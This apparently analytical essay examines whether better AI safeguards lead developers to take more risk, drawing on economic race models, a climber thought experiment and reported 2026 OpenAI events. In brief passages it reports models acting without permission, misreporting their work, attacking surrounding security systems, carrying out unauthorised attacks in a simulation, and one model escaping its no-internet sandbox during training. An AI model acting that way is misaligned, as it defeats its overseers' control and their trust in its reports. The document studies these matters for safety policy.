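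As Trammell's model predicts, capability rose once there was more safety work to support it. But this doesn't show whether the safeguards raised or lowered the risk of a catastrophe, which depends on what OpenAI would have done without them. Suppose releasing a model with no new safeguards carries 10 units of risk, and releasing it with them carries 2. The safeguards remove 8 units if OpenAI would have released the model anyway, but add 2 if it would never have done so. They reduce the risk on average if the chance of an unprotected release was above 20 per cent. The offset fraction is 0.25 if that chance was 50 per cent, and 2.25 if it was 10 per cent.

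OpenAI's written rules suggest that it was unlikely to release a model with weaker protection, but its delays lasted only weeks. Competition would have made an indefinite delay much more damaging to the company. Without the safeguards, OpenAI would probably have released a similar model eventually. If so, the safeguards probably reduced the risk.

OpenAI's safeguards improved a great deal by its own measures. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, so attempts, or the damage done by each success, would have to rise almost fivefold to cancel the gain. Astra was also much better at hacking than Sol, so the damage from each success could well have risen.

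OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that most reliably acts as people intend. In one OpenAI test, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

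The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is evidence against the idea that developers always offset better safeguards by taking more risk. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. OpenAI held back more than it had in the spring, even though its safeguards had improved.

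New information about the danger probably explains this. On 20 September, another OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot during training. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most powerful models. In terms of Trammell's model, the company had learned that S was lower than it had thought.

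Not all other developers slowed down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's pause with Meta's acceleration. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be true, but Anthropic was clearly giving its safeguards as a reason not to slow down. The objection from 2024 therefore no longer holds for every developer, though the industry as a whole still seems much closer to full speed than to a standstill.

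### The climber who is certain to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could be harmful for a different reason. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong because she would climb higher before falling, and die instead of breaking a few bones.

They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

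1. A safety failure will happen at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures mean that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask readers to decide which premise to reject.

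An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard relies on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect control also keeps getting harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. AI could itself help with safety, but even if its power to protect usually matched its power to harm, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief period when protection fell behind could be enough for a catastrophe.

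Another reply is to limit the damage, as a net below the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues see the same obstacles to this, and add that such measures may also delay the failure until AI is more powerful. They accept that some measures could pass the test, just as handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher but could also give her something to grab as she fell.

A third reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first successful attack will be larger, but saving it is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but doubt that AI disasters would be this independent, because a small early disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a larger one.

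The first premise, that AI will eventually fail despite safeguards, is the weakest. The obstacles cited for it show that perfect safety is very hard to achieve, but not that a failure is certain. Suppose AI without safeguards fails early and kills 10,000 people, while AI with safeguards either never fails or fails later and kills 50,000. The safeguards then save lives on average if the chance of the later failure is below 20 per cent. If the later failure would kill 10 million people, the chance must be below 0.1 per cent. The argument is therefore unconvincing for moderate disasters but harder to dismiss for the largest ones. It also assumes that developers keep building more powerful AI. If something stops them before a failure would be catastrophic, the safeguards do no harm.

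### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A law that requires more safety can also lead a developer to invest less in it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. Each pays for the safety it adds, and they share the revenue from the finished product.

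The simplest game that Laufer and colleagues analyse involves only safety. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 4, which the two firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows what happens under three rules.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety of finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
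|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Finished product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 2 and finished product 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With no rule, each firm adds one unit of safety. When the law requires the finished product to reach 1.8, the developer knows that the specialist must meet this standard regardless. The developer therefore adds nothing, the specialist does all the work, and the product ends up less safe than without the rule. In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 has this effect.

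The last row shows how a better legal rule can help both firms. Without it, each firm pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the revenue, so both add too little. The rule binds both firms, so neither can leave the work to the other.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires in every game of a broad class, in which costs rise with the square of investment and firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. A rule that applies only to the general developer never backfires in their model. Nobody has yet observed a rule backfiring this way in the AI industry. In the model, the developer does less safety work because someone else has to do it, not because it feels safer, so the effect isn't risk compensation.

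The result also depends on who bears the costs of unsafe AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which business customers bear some of these costs and will therefore pay more for safer AI. In that market, competition among the customers generally leads the developer to invest more in safety.

### Developers in competition

Competition between developers is more likely to cause risk compensation. Robert Trager and colleagues modelled companies that must trade safety against performance, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned their model into an interactive web tool. According to Mint, OpenAI faced such a trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that persists with difficult tasks may also be more likely to overstep its limits.

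In Trager's model, a safety breakthrough lets every company offer the same performance at less risk. But a company can also use the breakthrough to offer more performance at the old level of risk, and may have to do so to keep up with its rivals, so competition can cancel the whole safety gain. A small breakthrough may not reduce the risk, while a large one helps because more performance eventually becomes too expensive. Modeling Cooperation adds that a breakthrough can increase the total risk in the model, but only under assumptions unlikely to hold in practice.

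As in Trammell's model, safety research helps most when companies are reckless, because they are already at the limit of what they can build. If companies are fairly cautious, small safety improvements may simply encourage them to move closer to that limit.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two competing firms would slow down without a law requiring it. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster is a risk only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research. A firm can race at full speed or "pace", which means holding back so that its capability rises only as fast as safety.

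Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms pace only if the disaster risk is high enough, because avoiding a small risk isn't worth losing the lead. Suppose safety research moves at half the maximum speed of capability, and the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead. With their illustrative profit figures, firms cannot sustain pacing if that risk is below 0.5 per unit of time. Above 1, pacing is stable and permanent racing isn't. Between 0.5 and 1, either can happen.

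If a new safeguard cuts the risk from 1.1 to 0.4, it backfires, because firms that had been pacing, and so faced no risk, now race and face a risk of 0.4. But if safety research also speeds up to 0.9 of the maximum speed of capability, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing is then stable even at a risk of 0.4, because a firm gains so little by racing. In this model, faster safety research encourages firms to pace, but a safeguard that makes it less dangerous to run ahead of that research can lead them to race.

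*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which unsafe development was faster. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had done before. This is some direct evidence of how people behave in such a race, but the players had far less to lose than a company or a country.

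### Measures that leave less room for compensation

A cap on capability prevents developers from responding to better safeguards by building more capable systems. If a law had held capability at 1 in Trammell's model, increasing safety work from 2 to 4 would have raised the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.78. The cap has to apply to every developer that could build a dangerous system, or development will move to those it doesn't cover. It also rules out whatever benefits a more capable system would have brought.

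Making computing power more expensive is a less reliable way to slow developers down, because they also need that power for safety research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) shows in a model that cheaper computing can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power.

Better information about risk can raise the chance of survival without any new safeguard. Suppose a developer in Trammell's model believes that S is 8 when it is really 4. It chooses a capability of 7, and the chance of survival is 0.17. If tests show it the true value, it cuts capability to 3 and the chance rises to 0.47. But a developer that wrongly believes S is 2 chooses a capability of 1, with a survival chance of 0.78. Learning the true value would lead it to raise capability to 3, which would lower the chance to 0.47. Tests of dangerous abilities are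 therefore most useful where developers are overconfident.

Developers also need to know about each other's progress. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh show that hidden progress makes such restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly races can build a larger lead before its rival notices. If the disaster risk is moderate, firms can keep to a slower pace only if each would soon notice the other racing.

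Quick detection isn't enough to make firms stop if they distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also considers firms that suspect their rival will never stop. If trust is very low, both firms keep going until a disaster happens. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm would rather wait until it has seen the other stop.
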